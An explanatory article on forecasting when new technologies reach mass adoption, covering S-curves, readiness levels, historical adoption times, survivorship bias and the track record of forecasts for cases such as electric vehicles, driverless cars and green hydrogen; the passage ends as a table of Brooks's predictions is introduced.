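# Forecasting when a new technology will reach mass adoption, and the case for cautious estimates

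## What is being forecast, and what makes an estimate cautious?

Technology forecasting means predicting what new machines, materials and methods will do, when they will arrive and how quickly people will adopt them. It became an organised discipline in the United States after the Second World War, when the government wanted to know which technologies would matter to the military, and private companies took it up in the 1960s and 1970s. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) distinguishes several things a forecast may predict, including the invention itself, its timing, its performance and its rate of diffusion, or how quickly it spreads among users.

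Developers, investors and governments often care most about diffusion. A carmaker has to choose the size of a battery factory years before it knows how many electric cars it will sell, and a government has to decide when to strengthen the electricity grid. Both need a date for mass adoption, meaning use by a large share of the people or firms that could use the technology. The date means little unless the forecaster specifies the share and the population. Such dates often turn out to be too early, partly because people mistake the date of one event for the date of another.

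### From demonstration to wide use

A technology can work in a laboratory, perhaps only once and with its inventors present, or even be on sale, without being widely used. Wide use also requires factories, suppliers, repair services, and buyers willing to give up what they already have.

Self-driving cars show how long the gaps can be. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. Twenty years later, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made such cars look practical to the public. In 2012 Brooks rode in a Google prototype on a Californian highway. By August 2026, 39 years after the talk, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, was running a commercial service and had a licence to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Its fleet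 was still tiny compared with the number of cars in the city.

Brooks argues that predictions go badly wrong when people jump between four time scales. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take far longer; Brooks counts sixty years of research behind today's large language models. After the demonstration there is often a gold rush, with a major improvement on the same idea every six months or so. Hype also changes within months. Brooks writes that no bus in San Francisco advertised "AI agents" in mid-2025, and that a year later nearly every AI advertisement on a bus was about them.

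Deployment at scale is also slow. Brooks estimates that it takes twenty years or more even for software, which costs almost nothing to copy, because some firms wait to see how others fare and some do not want to change the way they work. Linux, the free operating system, dates from 1991, and every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Hardware takes longer because someone has to build the supply chains. Electrification and container shipping each took more than fifty years of continuous deployment to reshape the whole economy.

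The distinction between technical progress and adoption is useful because a person who watches a field improve every six months can easily expect customers to follow at the same speed. The durations deserve less trust, since they are one practitioner's rules of thumb and Brooks chose the cases to make a point, without sampling technologies. Brooks's *Deployment at scale takes decades* also includes an example from his own career, which deserves the same caution. It is a research result that took thirty years to start becoming practical and now drives new applications in drones and farm robots.

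Engineers have a standard measure for the early part of this road, the technology readiness level, or TRL. According to NASA, the American space agency, its researcher Stan Sadin conceived the scale in 1974 with seven levels, and the agency moved to nine in the 1990s. DiSSCo's *Technical Readiness Levels*, a list from a European research infrastructure, gives a line to each:

- Levels 1 to 3 run from basic principles, through a formulated concept, to an experimental proof of concept.
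- Levels 4 to 6 cover validation in the laboratory, then validation and finally demonstration in a relevant environment.
- Level 7 is a prototype at work in its operational environment, level 8 a complete and qualified system, and level 9 an actual system proven in operation.

The definitions of the technology readiness levels (TRLs) don't include prices, factories or buyers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Technology Readiness Levels* introduces the scale as a guide for programmes that support projects before they reach the market. A low TRL is therefore good evidence that mass adoption is not near, but a TRL of 9, the highest, is no evidence that it is. Waymo's taxis, which carry passengers through ordinary traffic, would be at or close to the top of the scale whether the fleet had 4,000 vehicles or 40 million. Self-driving cars are still an emerging technology, meaning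 one that works in demonstrations or early products but has reached at most a few percent of its eventual users.

### The S-curve and the people along it

Once a product is on sale, the share of people who have it usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly for some years, then steeply, then levelling off. The level at which it flattens is the ceiling, and the moment of fastest growth is the turning point. Growth is slow at first because the product is expensive and unfamiliar, and few people trust it. Each new user makes it more familiar to others, and larger production runs tend to bring the price down, so growth speeds up. Later, growth slows because the people still without the product are those who want it least. The ceiling may be below 100%, because some people will never want the product at any price.

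Everett Rogers, an American sociologist whose book on the diffusion of innovations appeared in 1962, ordered adopters by the date they took up an innovation and found that the dates formed a bell curve, with most people near the average. He then divided the curve at whole standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) from the average date. The earliest 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority, and the last 16% laggards. The bell curve plots the number of new adopters each year, and the S-curve plots their running total.

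Rogers's percentages follow from where he divided adopters into groups, so they are a convention, not a finding about any particular product. They also leave out everyone who never adopts. The differences in temperament between the groups are more useful. Early adopters like novelty, while the majority wait until they see that a product is reliable and that many others already have it. An emerging technology has sold only to innovators and perhaps a few early adopters, whose enthusiasm is a poor guide to how the majority will behave.

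### A share of what, and among whom?

Electric cars show how much hangs on the definition. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the International Energy Agency, counts battery cars together with plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine. It puts their share of new cars sold in 2025 beside their share of all cars on the road:

| Place | Share of new cars sold | Share of cars on the road |
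|---|---|---|
| World | 25% | about 5% |
| Europe | 28% | about 5% |
| China | almost 55% | about 13% |
| Norway | about 97% | more than a third |

The two columns differ so much because cars last a long time. The IEA's figures for China imply sales of about 24 million cars a year and a fleet of roughly 340 million. A year's sales can therefore replace about 7% of the fleet, and even if every new car were electric from tomorrow, full replacement would take some fourteen years. In Norway, electric cars made up 97.7% of new registrations in November 2026, according to *Gut 20.000 neue E-Autos* (2026), a German news report. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Elbilen er ikke lenger et storbyfenomen* (2026) reported in the summer that the country had passed one million electric cars. *Bilkvartalet 1.kvartal 2026 del 1* (2026), from OFV, Norway's road traffic information council, puts the whole fleet at 2.91 million.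 One could defend saying that electric cars reached mass adoption in Norway years ago or that they still haven't, depending on the measure. Mass adoption is about use, and the share of cars on the road comes closer to measuring that than the share of sales.

The choice of population matters just as much. Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026) estimates that battery-electric cars were 6.4% of new-vehicle sales in the United States in the third quarter of 2026. The share had been above 10% a year earlier, because buyers were hurrying to use federal incentives before they expired. Including plug-in and ordinary hybrids raises the latest figure to nearly 25%. In California, the battery-electric share was 16.3%, according to the California Energy Commission's *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3* (2026). Kothari's *Used EVs Hit A Record Share Of Overall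 Used Car Sales* (2026) reported a share of 3.3% among used cars sold nationwide in September. In a small population, the share can depend on very few sales. Øystese's *I 31 kommuner er det ikke solgt en eneste fossilbil i år* (2026) found that the Norwegian municipality with the lowest electric share, at 50%, had only eight car sales in ten months.

A usable forecast specifies the share, population, measure and date in advance. Brooks did this in January 2018 when he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, so anyone can check his prediction. The IEA expects electric cars to take 29% of world car sales in 2026 (*Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets*, 2026). In its scenarios for 2035, electric vehicles take around half of sales, while the number on the road grows a little more than sixfold. Sixfold growth from 5% of the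 fleet comes to roughly three vehicles in ten, or fewer if the total fleet expands. Reading these scenarios as "half of all cars will be electric by 2035" would be a serious mistake, though an easy one to make.

### Dates, ranges and two ways to reach them

Forecasters express dates in several forms. A point forecast is a single date, such as 2038. A range gives two dates and the probability that the event falls between them. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

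A hypothetical forecaster might give a 10% chance that electric cars will reach half of new-car sales in the United States by 2031, a 50% chance by 2038 and a 90% chance by 2055. The median date is 2038, and the 80% range runs from 2031 to 2055, which is seven years before the median to seventeen years after it. Such lopsided ranges are common because an event can slip by decades but cannot happen before today. Someone who hears only "2038" doesn't learn how wide or lopsided the range is. If the forecaster sees more than a 50% chance that the event will never happen, there is no median date to report.

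Probabilities of this kind can be checked over many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

A group's forecast can also have a median, but it means something different. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed for military forecasting, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers circulate a summary, and the experts can then revise their answers. After several rounds, the organisers take the median answer as the group's view. This is the middle of the experts' answers and doesn't imply a 50% probability of adoption by that date, since ten experts could all answer 2038 while privately doubting it.

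Forecasters reach any of these dates by one of two methods, or a mixture. The inside view is based on the details of the case. A company with a promising battery prototype might allow two years to perfect it, one to build a factory and three to win customers, for a total of six. The outside view sets most of those details aside and starts from how long earlier kinds of battery took to get from this stage to wide use. The inside view leaves out delays that nobody has thought of. The outside view depends on which past cases count as comparable, and for something really new there may be few.

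The National Research Council describes Green and Armstrong's five-step procedure for forecasting by analogy, which comes close to a disciplined outside view. An administrator defines the situation to forecast and recruits experts, preferably five or more. The experts list as many similar past situations as they can, then rate how similar each one is and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. Finally, the administrator uses a rule to turn the ratings into a forecast, for instance by adopting the outcome of the closest analogy. Because the rule is fixed beforehand, nobody can choose the analogy after seeing which date it produces.

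### Three meanings of "cautious"

People use the word "cautious" (or "conservative") for estimates that have little in common.

A late estimate is a forecast moved later than the forecaster's median. For example, a forecaster whose median is 2038 might announce 2043. This lowers the risk of looking foolish if the technology has not reached mass adoption by the announced date, but that date is no longer the forecaster's middle guess.

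A past-based estimate stays close to what past levels and trends support. It does not have to predict late adoption. If a technology has grown quickly and steadily for ten years, the past-based estimate is continued growth, and a sceptic who predicts a sudden halt is departing from the record.

A planning date is the date a decision-maker prepares for, after weighing the harm of being too early against the harm of being too late. Because it is a choice rather than a prediction, a person can expect mass adoption in 2038 and sensibly prepare for it to happen in 2032.

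Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Hver fjerde nye lastebil elektrisk i år* that a quarter of the new lorries sold in Norway from January to November 2026 were electric, but only 3,684 of the 63,664 lorries on the road were. The figures imply sales of about 5,000 lorries of all kinds a year. Suppose a grid company wants to know when half of all Norwegian lorries will be electric. Its forecaster expects the state to cut its subsidy, which covers up to 60% of the extra cost of an electric lorry, and estimates a median date of 2040. To be safe, the forecaster publishes a later date, 2045.

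A colleague would rather extrapolate from the past trend. If the electric share of new lorries has been rising by seven percentage points a year and keeps doing so, half the fleet will be electric in about 2036. That is four years *earlier* than the median date.

The company's managers plan for 2032, which is about the earliest year the pace of replacement allows, even if every lorry sold from now on were electric. They choose this early date because a depot that cannot get power would cost them far more than a cable that lies half idle for a few years. A bank that lends money for chargers at the same depots could accept the same median date of 2040 and, just as cautiously, plan for 2045, because its loans go bad if the lorries come late.

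## How long have new technologies taken to reach wide use?

Economists and engineers have measured adoption times for well over a hundred technologies, and adoption usually takes decades. Their figures differ a good deal, mostly because they use different start and end points. For example, the 17 years often quoted for software and the 45 years often quoted for the spread of inventions between countries measure different things.

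### From invention to a fifth of the peak

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) asked how soon a newly invented low-carbon technology could make a difference to emissions. They followed 13 products, including several household goods, from invention to widespread commercialisation. They generally dated invention to the first laboratory test of a prototype. They defined widespread commercialisation as the point when the number in use, or capacity for power stations, first reached 20% of its peak. Most of the dates refer to a single country that was an early market.

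| Technology and market | Invention | First sale | 20% of peak | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash card and cash machine, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LED light bulb, UK | 1992 | 2002 | not reached by 2016 | 24 so far |
| Video recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery, world | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
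| Compact fluorescent bulb, UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Gas turbine power station (combined cycle), UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar panels on the grid, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

New technologies have taken a median of 32 years to reach wide use. The median wait was 18 years before the first sale and 18 years after it, so counting only from the first sale typically leaves out about half the time.

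Power generation technologies took a median of 43 years to reach wide use, compared with 27 for consumer and other end-use products. Power stations last for decades, so owners replace them slowly, and large units take time to develop. Products that replaced something familiar, such as the flat-screen television, took a median of 27 years, while those that created a new market took 35.5. Video recorders and cash machines are in the second group, but both took less than 30 years. Gross and colleagues warn against relying on these differences because the groups are very small.

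Even the fastest of the 13 took twice as long as many people would guess. In *How long does energy innovation take?*, Rogan describes asking energy engineering students in Cork how many years a new way of generating electricity would need to reach 20% of the market. Some first guessed eight to ten, but all four power technologies in the table took at least 39 years.

The car took 69 years to reach 20% of its peak use, even though Americans took to cars quickly in the early twentieth century. The US had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, the highest count in the data, and it passed a fifth of that number in 1954. Population and incomes grew throughout the century, which raised the peak and so made the 20% date later. For products that are still spreading, the estimated date can be too early, because Gross and colleagues had to treat the current number in use as the peak. If that number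 later doubles, the product will have reached 20% of its peak later than they estimated.

### How long inventions take to reach a country

Economists who study growth have measured the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country, rather than the time it takes to reach wide use. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries.

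Few countries have a record of their first telephone or tractor, so researchers infer the arrival date from later use. On a logarithmic scale, use climbs steeply just after a technology arrives and then more gently, so the bend in a country's curve gives a clue to when the technology arrived.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this approach to 31 technologies and 139 countries, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They found an average lag of 41 years. The averages for single technologies run from 2 years for 4G networks to 117 for mechanical spindles and 119 for steam and motor ships. The method is rough and sometimes dates a technology's arrival to before its invention. The researchers discarded estimates that fell more than ten years before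 the invention, along with those that were statistically imprecise, which left 57% of the pairs of country and technology.

Differences between technologies account for about 58% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries for about 28%. The kind of technology is therefore a better guide for forecasting than the country.

These lags end when a technology reaches a country, which may be long before most people there have it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies, once they have a technology, use it about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. In their example, Vietnam had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980. The 41-year average is therefore a poor estimate of the time to mass adoption, and is too short for most countries. It also covers many poor countries, so it is of little use for predicting how soon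 an invention will reach a rich one.

### Where the software figure comes from

For software, a commonly quoted range is 11 to 23 years, with an average of 17. It goes back to Redwine and Riddle (1985), in *Software Technology Maturation*, a paper for a software engineering conference in London. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, sets out their method in detail. They took 14 case studies, which included the Unix operating system, compilers, structured programming and a US Air Force regulation on buying software. They then dated each one's passage through six phases:

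1. Basic research.
2. Concept formulation, when people begin to discuss a solution informally.
3. Development and extension.
4. Improvement and use inside the group that developed it.
5. Improvement and use outside that group.
6. Popularisation, with milestones at 40% and 70% of the community.

Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, explains that the 17 years run from concept formulation to the point where popularisation could be considered, so they end before the technology has reached 40% of its community. Redwine and Riddle also found that a technology took an average of 7.5 years after its development to become widely available. Neither figure measures the time to mass adoption, so neither conflicts with Brooks's longer estimate for deploying software at scale.

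Pfleeger objects that the study defines "technology" loosely enough to include products, standards and whole fields of research, which makes the times hard to compare. Pfleeger also objects that its milestones refer to the entire software community, although many tools suit only part of it. A programming language designed for writing compilers may have reached everyone who needs it while most programmers have never used it.

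### Is adoption speeding up?

Many people argue that old adoption times no longer matter because technologies now spread much faster, and cross-country research seems to support them. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Fink and colleagues estimate that the adoption lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later a technology was invented, which adds up to a fall of two-thirds over a century. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that countries lagging behind have caught up three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on earlier ones.

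Part of this acceleration depends on the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, but they date 2G, 3G and 4G from their commercial launch. Solar's total therefore includes the decades before it reached the grid, while 4G's leaves out its development before 2009. The mobile figures also include everyone who lives within reach of a signal, even people without a phone. Studies can also choose very different dates for the same technology. Gross and colleagues date the invention of wind power to 1957, while Fink and colleagues date it to 1978, when a large turbine started up in Denmark.

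Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), addresses the same question using a much larger collection of S-curves. Wagenvoort and three co-authors began with 1,362 historical data series and narrowed them to 120 mature technologies, ranging from canals to mobile phones. They removed series that were too short, were too erratic or largely duplicated others, and required each technology to have reached at least 80% of its ceiling. The thesis then builds a forecasting method on these 120 cases.

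The technologies spread at very different speeds. Wagenvoort measures speed by the initial growth rate, which is how fast use grows each year while it is still far below its ceiling. The slowest technologies grew at about 4% a year, and a long tail of others grew much faster. On the S-curve that Wagenvoort fits, climbing from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 5.9 years divided by the growth rate. That is about 147 years at a rate of 0.04 and about 15 years at 0.4.

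Growth rates also rise roughly exponentially with the start date of each series. Wagenvoort cautions that new technologies that spread slowly may be missing from the data because they have not had time to reach 80% of their ceiling.

On the same curve, climbing from 1% to 80% of the ceiling takes about 7.3 years divided by the growth rate. A technology at 1% in 1900 had 125 years to reach 80% by 2025, so it needed a growth rate of only 0.06 to enter the collection. One at 1% in 1990 had 35 years and needed a rate of 0.21, and one at 1% in 2010 needed 0.49. Average growth rates in such a collection would therefore rise even if the true speed of adoption had never changed.

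The 80% rule cannot exclude fast technologies from the distant past, however. A technology that had spread through the nineteenth century as quickly as the mobile phone did through the late twentieth would have reached its ceiling long ago, so it would qualify. A fairer test is therefore whether the fastest technologies of recent decades spread faster than the fastest of earlier times.

Newer technologies have shorter adoption lags in the estimates by Fink and colleagues. Of the 18 technologies in their table that date from before 1950, air passenger travel has the shortest average lag, at 28 years. Of the 13 that came later, ten have averages below 20 years, including the personal computer (14) and the internet (6). The averages somewhat understate the lags for newer technologies, because a country is counted only after the technology has arrived there. The average for heart surgery covers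 16 countries, while the one for electricity covers 73. Still, the gap is wide, and missing countries seem unlikely to explain all of it.

The three recent technologies that took more than 20 years to reach the average country are wind power (23), electric cars (37) and solar power (56). Solar power took longer than electricity itself, which took 49 years. Adoption has sped up for digital technologies and some others, such as organ transplants, but the record gives little reason to expect the same of new energy equipment.

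AI chatbots have spread very quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults, and 49% said they used chatbots (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026). The share was about a third in 2024, but the question's wording has since changed (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). The earlier survey asked whether people had *ever* used a chatbot, which would include anyone who tried one once and gave up, so the true growth may be larger than the two figures suggest.

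This is quick by any of the measures above. The mobile phone needed 16 years on the American market to reach a fifth of its peak. But chatbots spread easily because they run on phones and computers that people already own, and anyone can try one for free. This fits the pattern Gross and colleagues describe, in which products that need no new infrastructure tend to spread sooner. If we counted from the first of Brooks's sixty years of research, however, the chatbot would be one of the slower technologies in the table.

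The 49% also covers very different degrees of use. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily and 4% use them almost constantly. Businesses take even longer to change how they work. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2026 that the economy has a lot of inertia and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Personal use of chatbots by American adults has arguably reached mass adoption, but that is little indication of how far firms have reorganised their work around AI.

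### Counting only the successes

Most of these figures describe technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues left out "failed" technologies, partly because good data on them are scarce, and Wagenvoort's 80% rule has a similar effect. Someone forecasting an emerging technology doesn't yet know whether it will succeed, so estimates based only on past successes are too early.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose ten technologies reached the market at various times. Four of them reached wide use, after 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. Their makers abandoned three others. The last three still sell only to a few enthusiasts 25 years after launch.

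Suppose that four of ten new technologies have reached wide use, three of them within 25 years. A historian who studies only the four successes would conclude that a new technology has a 75% chance of reaching wide use within 25 years. Someone who followed all ten from the start would estimate the chance at 30%.

| Group counted | In wide use by year 25 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 3 of 4 | 75% |
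| All ten | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The median wait also rises, from 17.5 years for the four successes to at least 25 years for the full group. If the last three technologies never reach wide use, the full group has no median.

A historical record that leaves out abandoned technologies makes success look more likely than it is. Leaving out technologies that have not yet reached wide use makes adoption look faster, because the quick cases reach it first and are recorded first. A forecaster estimating how long a technology will take if it succeeds can reasonably ignore the failures but still needs the slow cases.

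In 2016 LEDs were only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes, so they had not reached wide use by the definition that Gross and colleagues adopted. Their calculation nevertheless counts the 24 years up to 2016 as the full time. If LED bulbs needed 39 years or more, this one technology would raise the median for all 13 from 32 years to 39. The median stays at 32 only if the bulbs reached the threshold by 2024.

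The software study has a similar problem on a larger scale. By Locklear's account, only six of the 14 cases had reached popularisation by 1985. Five more were in use outside the groups that developed them, one was still used mainly within its own group, and two were in development. If the 17-year average comes from only those six, including the other eight would probably have raised it. Some software technologies also gain users and then lose them. Pfleeger describes firms that gave their programmers CASE tools, which automate parts of software design, before the tools disappeared from the market.

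Correcting for slow cases takes more care when some technologies are young. Suppose the three waiting technologies in the example had been on sale for only 12 years. Whether they will reach wide use by year 25 would be unknown, so the true share that does could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Statisticians handle this by counting each case only for as long as they have observed it. At year 10, one technology out of ten reaches wide use, leaving 90% without it. After year 12 the three young ones drop out of the count and six remain, including the three abandoned ones, which will never reach wide use. One of those six reaches it at year 15 and one of the remaining five at year 20. The share still without wide use is therefore 0.9 × 5/6 × 4/5, or 60%, and the estimated chance of reaching it by year 25 is 40%.

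The 40% estimate assumes the young technologies will fare about as well after year 12 as the older ones did. If they are slower, perhaps because they need new infrastructure, the estimate is too high.

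## How accurate have forecasts of new technologies been?

Slow adoption in the past would matter less to planners if forecasters had allowed for it. Researchers can check whether they did by comparing forecasts whose target dates have passed with what happened. This is difficult because many old forecasts don't define what would count as success, and few state how confident the forecaster was.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

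In 1967, the American nuclear strategist and futurist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. After the century ended, Albright (2002) had a panel assess the accuracy of the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

The eight judges came from a range of scientific fields and had worked in industry and universities. Each independently graded every forecast from 1 to 5. Forecasts that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant that the innovation had not arrived but still might, a 4 that the forecast was wrong, and a 5 that it left the judge wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. About 45% passed, according to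 Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

The judges gave some of their best grades to forecasts of the pervasive use of computers in business and of satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. They gave very low grades to forecasts of human hibernation and of the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, defence and aerospace.

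Albright attributes the greater accuracy of the computing forecasts to sustained trends. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, kept making computing cheaper. Lower costs let more people experiment, and their work kept the trend going. If this is right, forecasters should do better with any technology that has a long record of falling costs. But the computing forecasts may also have been easier. Large companies were already buying computers in 1967, so predicting that business would use them everywhere was much safer than predicting hibernation. Muehlhauser notes that there is no poll of other experts from the time to show how obvious each forecast seemed.

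Kahn and Wiener's forecasts can be judged against their own stated confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Because that statement is vague, Muehlhauser checks it against another passage in the book, a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations on which Kahn and Wiener would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the 100 main forecasts were all more likely than those on the second list, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of them a chance of more than 83%.

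On one reading that Muehlhauser considers, Kahn and Wiener expected at least 83 of the 100 innovations, and about 45 arrived. They were overconfident even on a more charitable reading, in which they meant a probability as low as 65%. Untrained people do much better on general knowledge questions. When they claim to be 90% sure, they are right 70 to 80% of the time.

The study is much less informative about whether forecast dates tend to be too early or too late. All 100 forecasts had the same deadline, so the judges counted an innovation that arrived in 1970 the same as one that arrived in 1999. The only error they could record was an innovation failing to arrive by the deadline. Measuring errors in both directions requires a separate date for each forecast.

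### Are dates usually too early?

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared predicted dates with actual ones and tested whether nine attributes of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

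Fye and colleagues conclude that expert opinion is best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. A forecaster could reasonably combine the two by asking specialists whether a new battery will ever be practical, then using past growth rates to estimate how long it will take to spread.

Forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, as they had in Albright's study, though nothing else in the data explained why. Government forecasts needed more interpretation to score than others, but came true about as often.

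Surprisingly, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. This is evidence against a rule of adding years to every forecast date.

However, the error in a predicted date can be measured only after the event has happened. Suppose the predicted dates of 100 forecasts have passed. Twenty of the events happened earlier than predicted, 20 happened later, and 60 have not happened. The errors are evenly split among the 40 events that happened, but the other 60 forecasts were also too optimistic, because those events will come late or never. In total, 80 of the 100 forecasts were too optimistic. If Fye and colleagues compared dates only for events that had happened, their balanced result is compatible with a strong optimistic bias among forecasts as a whole.

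### Promises from the people selling the technology

Developers and investors usually get their predicted dates from people with a stake in the technology. Slate's *When Is That Breakthrough Technology Coming?* (2017) collects 81 predictions, most of which put an innovation "five to 10 years" away. That range is convenient because it is close enough to excite people and far enough away that hardly anyone will check the prediction.

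The magazine compiled the list to illustrate a cliché, so the list can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but some entries are easy to check. In April 1998 an enthusiast for online groceries predicted that all grocery ordering would be online in five or ten years. More than 17 years later, in August 2015, online orders were about 2% of store sales, according to another entry. In 2017 Uber envisioned launching a network of flying cars in 2023, but no such service exists yet. A few developments came sooner than predicted. For example, a 2017 estimate said a program would need five to ten years to beat a professional at the computer game StarCraft, but it took less than two.

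Slate also noticed that many of its forecasters confused the invention of a device with its widespread adoption. Virtual reality headsets were on sale by 2017, as predicted, but they cost about $360 and few households had one.

Gartner, a research firm, publishes yearly Hype Cycle charts that rate how long each new technology will take to reach mainstream adoption. The ratings are less than two years, two to five years, five to ten years, and more than ten years. They are better for testing forecasts than scattered quotations because Gartner rates many technologies at once. A fair test would have to follow every technology on an old chart, including those that Gartner dropped from later ones, to avoid counting only the successes.

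#### Driverless cars

In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have self-driving cars in less than five years. Many others made similar promises. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a 2017 chart of 20 predictions by senior executives. Eighteen of them should have come true by the start of 2026, some of them seven years earlier. Brooks found that none had come true, even late.

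Brooks does not count a car as driverless if remote staff sometimes tell it what to do. A more lenient judge might give some credit for the taxis that Waymo now runs. The 18 failures are also closer to one large shared mistake than to 18 separate ones, because the executives were all making predictions about the same technology at about the same time, and presumably read the same news and watched the same demonstrations.

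Forecasts made only months ahead have sometimes been wrong too. In October 2025 the head of Tesla announced that its supervised taxi service in Austin, which had started with 30 cars, would grow to 500 by the end of the year. By November Tesla planned to double the fleet to 60. It had also intended to operate in six more cities by the end of 2025, but it was not operating in any of them by then.

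Waymo's promises over the same period were much more reliable. It said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and did. For 2026 it promised five more cities, for a total of ten, and by September it had opened to the public in 14, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo had already launched in new cities several times, whereas Tesla had yet to run an unsupervised service for paying customers anywhere.

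#### Green hydrogen

Green hydrogen is hydrogen made by splitting water with renewable electricity, using machines called electrolysers. It could replace fossil fuels in steelmaking and shipping, which are difficult to electrify. Odenweller and Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects worldwide announced for 2023 in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*. They compared three yearly editions of the IEA's project database with the plants that were running.

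The 2021 edition of the database listed 4.3 gigawatts (GW) of electrolysers that developers planned to open in 2023. The figure fell to 2.6 GW in the 2022 edition and 1.0 GW in the 2023 edition, and 0.3 GW actually opened, or 7% of the original plan. Even that 7% overstates the accuracy of the early announcements, because most of the plants that opened were added to the database later. Of the capacity listed in the 2021 edition, virtually none opened on time, 86% was late and 14% disappeared from the database. The result for 2022 was similar, with 6% of the planned capacity opening.

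Projects on the 2021 and 2022 lists opened on time only if their owners had already committed the money, a step called the final investment decision. Even among projects on the 2022 list that had reached this stage or were under construction, only 8% of the capacity was ready in 2023.

The delays have continued. Under the developers' 2021 plans, the world would have had 7.1 GW of capacity by the end of 2023, including plants from earlier years. It had about 0.9 GW. IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026) reports that capacity doubled in 2025 to just over 4 GW, with more than 2.5 GW under construction for 2026. If all of that opens on time, the total will be roughly 6.5 GW, probably still short of the 7.1 GW planned for 2023.

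Dates further ahead are slipping too. In 2025 the IEA's *Only a small fraction of the total project pipeline can realistically start* estimated that half of the announced projects would start later than their developers had said. The pipeline for 2030, which also includes hydrogen from fossil fuels with carbon capture, has since shrunk from 37 million to 27 million tonnes a year, of which only 4.3 million has committed funding.

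These figures are stronger evidence than the driverless-car chart, because Odenweller and Ueckerdt followed every project in a database instead of picking out memorable failures. But the pandemic, high electricity prices and rising interest rates all hit projects in those two years, and large, customised plants tend to run late anyway. Solar panels and wind turbines, which factories make in standard units, have a much better record. The 7% figure is therefore a poor guide to when a new phone or heat pump will catch on.

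### A cautious forecaster's public record

Brooks has tested his own cautious approach to forecasting in public. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) put dates on more than 40 developments in cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050.

Most of the dates are "no earlier than" a given year, some are "by" a given year, and a few are "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled the last of the predictions dated before 2030, leaving 19 open. The table gives a selection from all three fields, with outcomes as Brooks reported them except where newer figures exist for cars.

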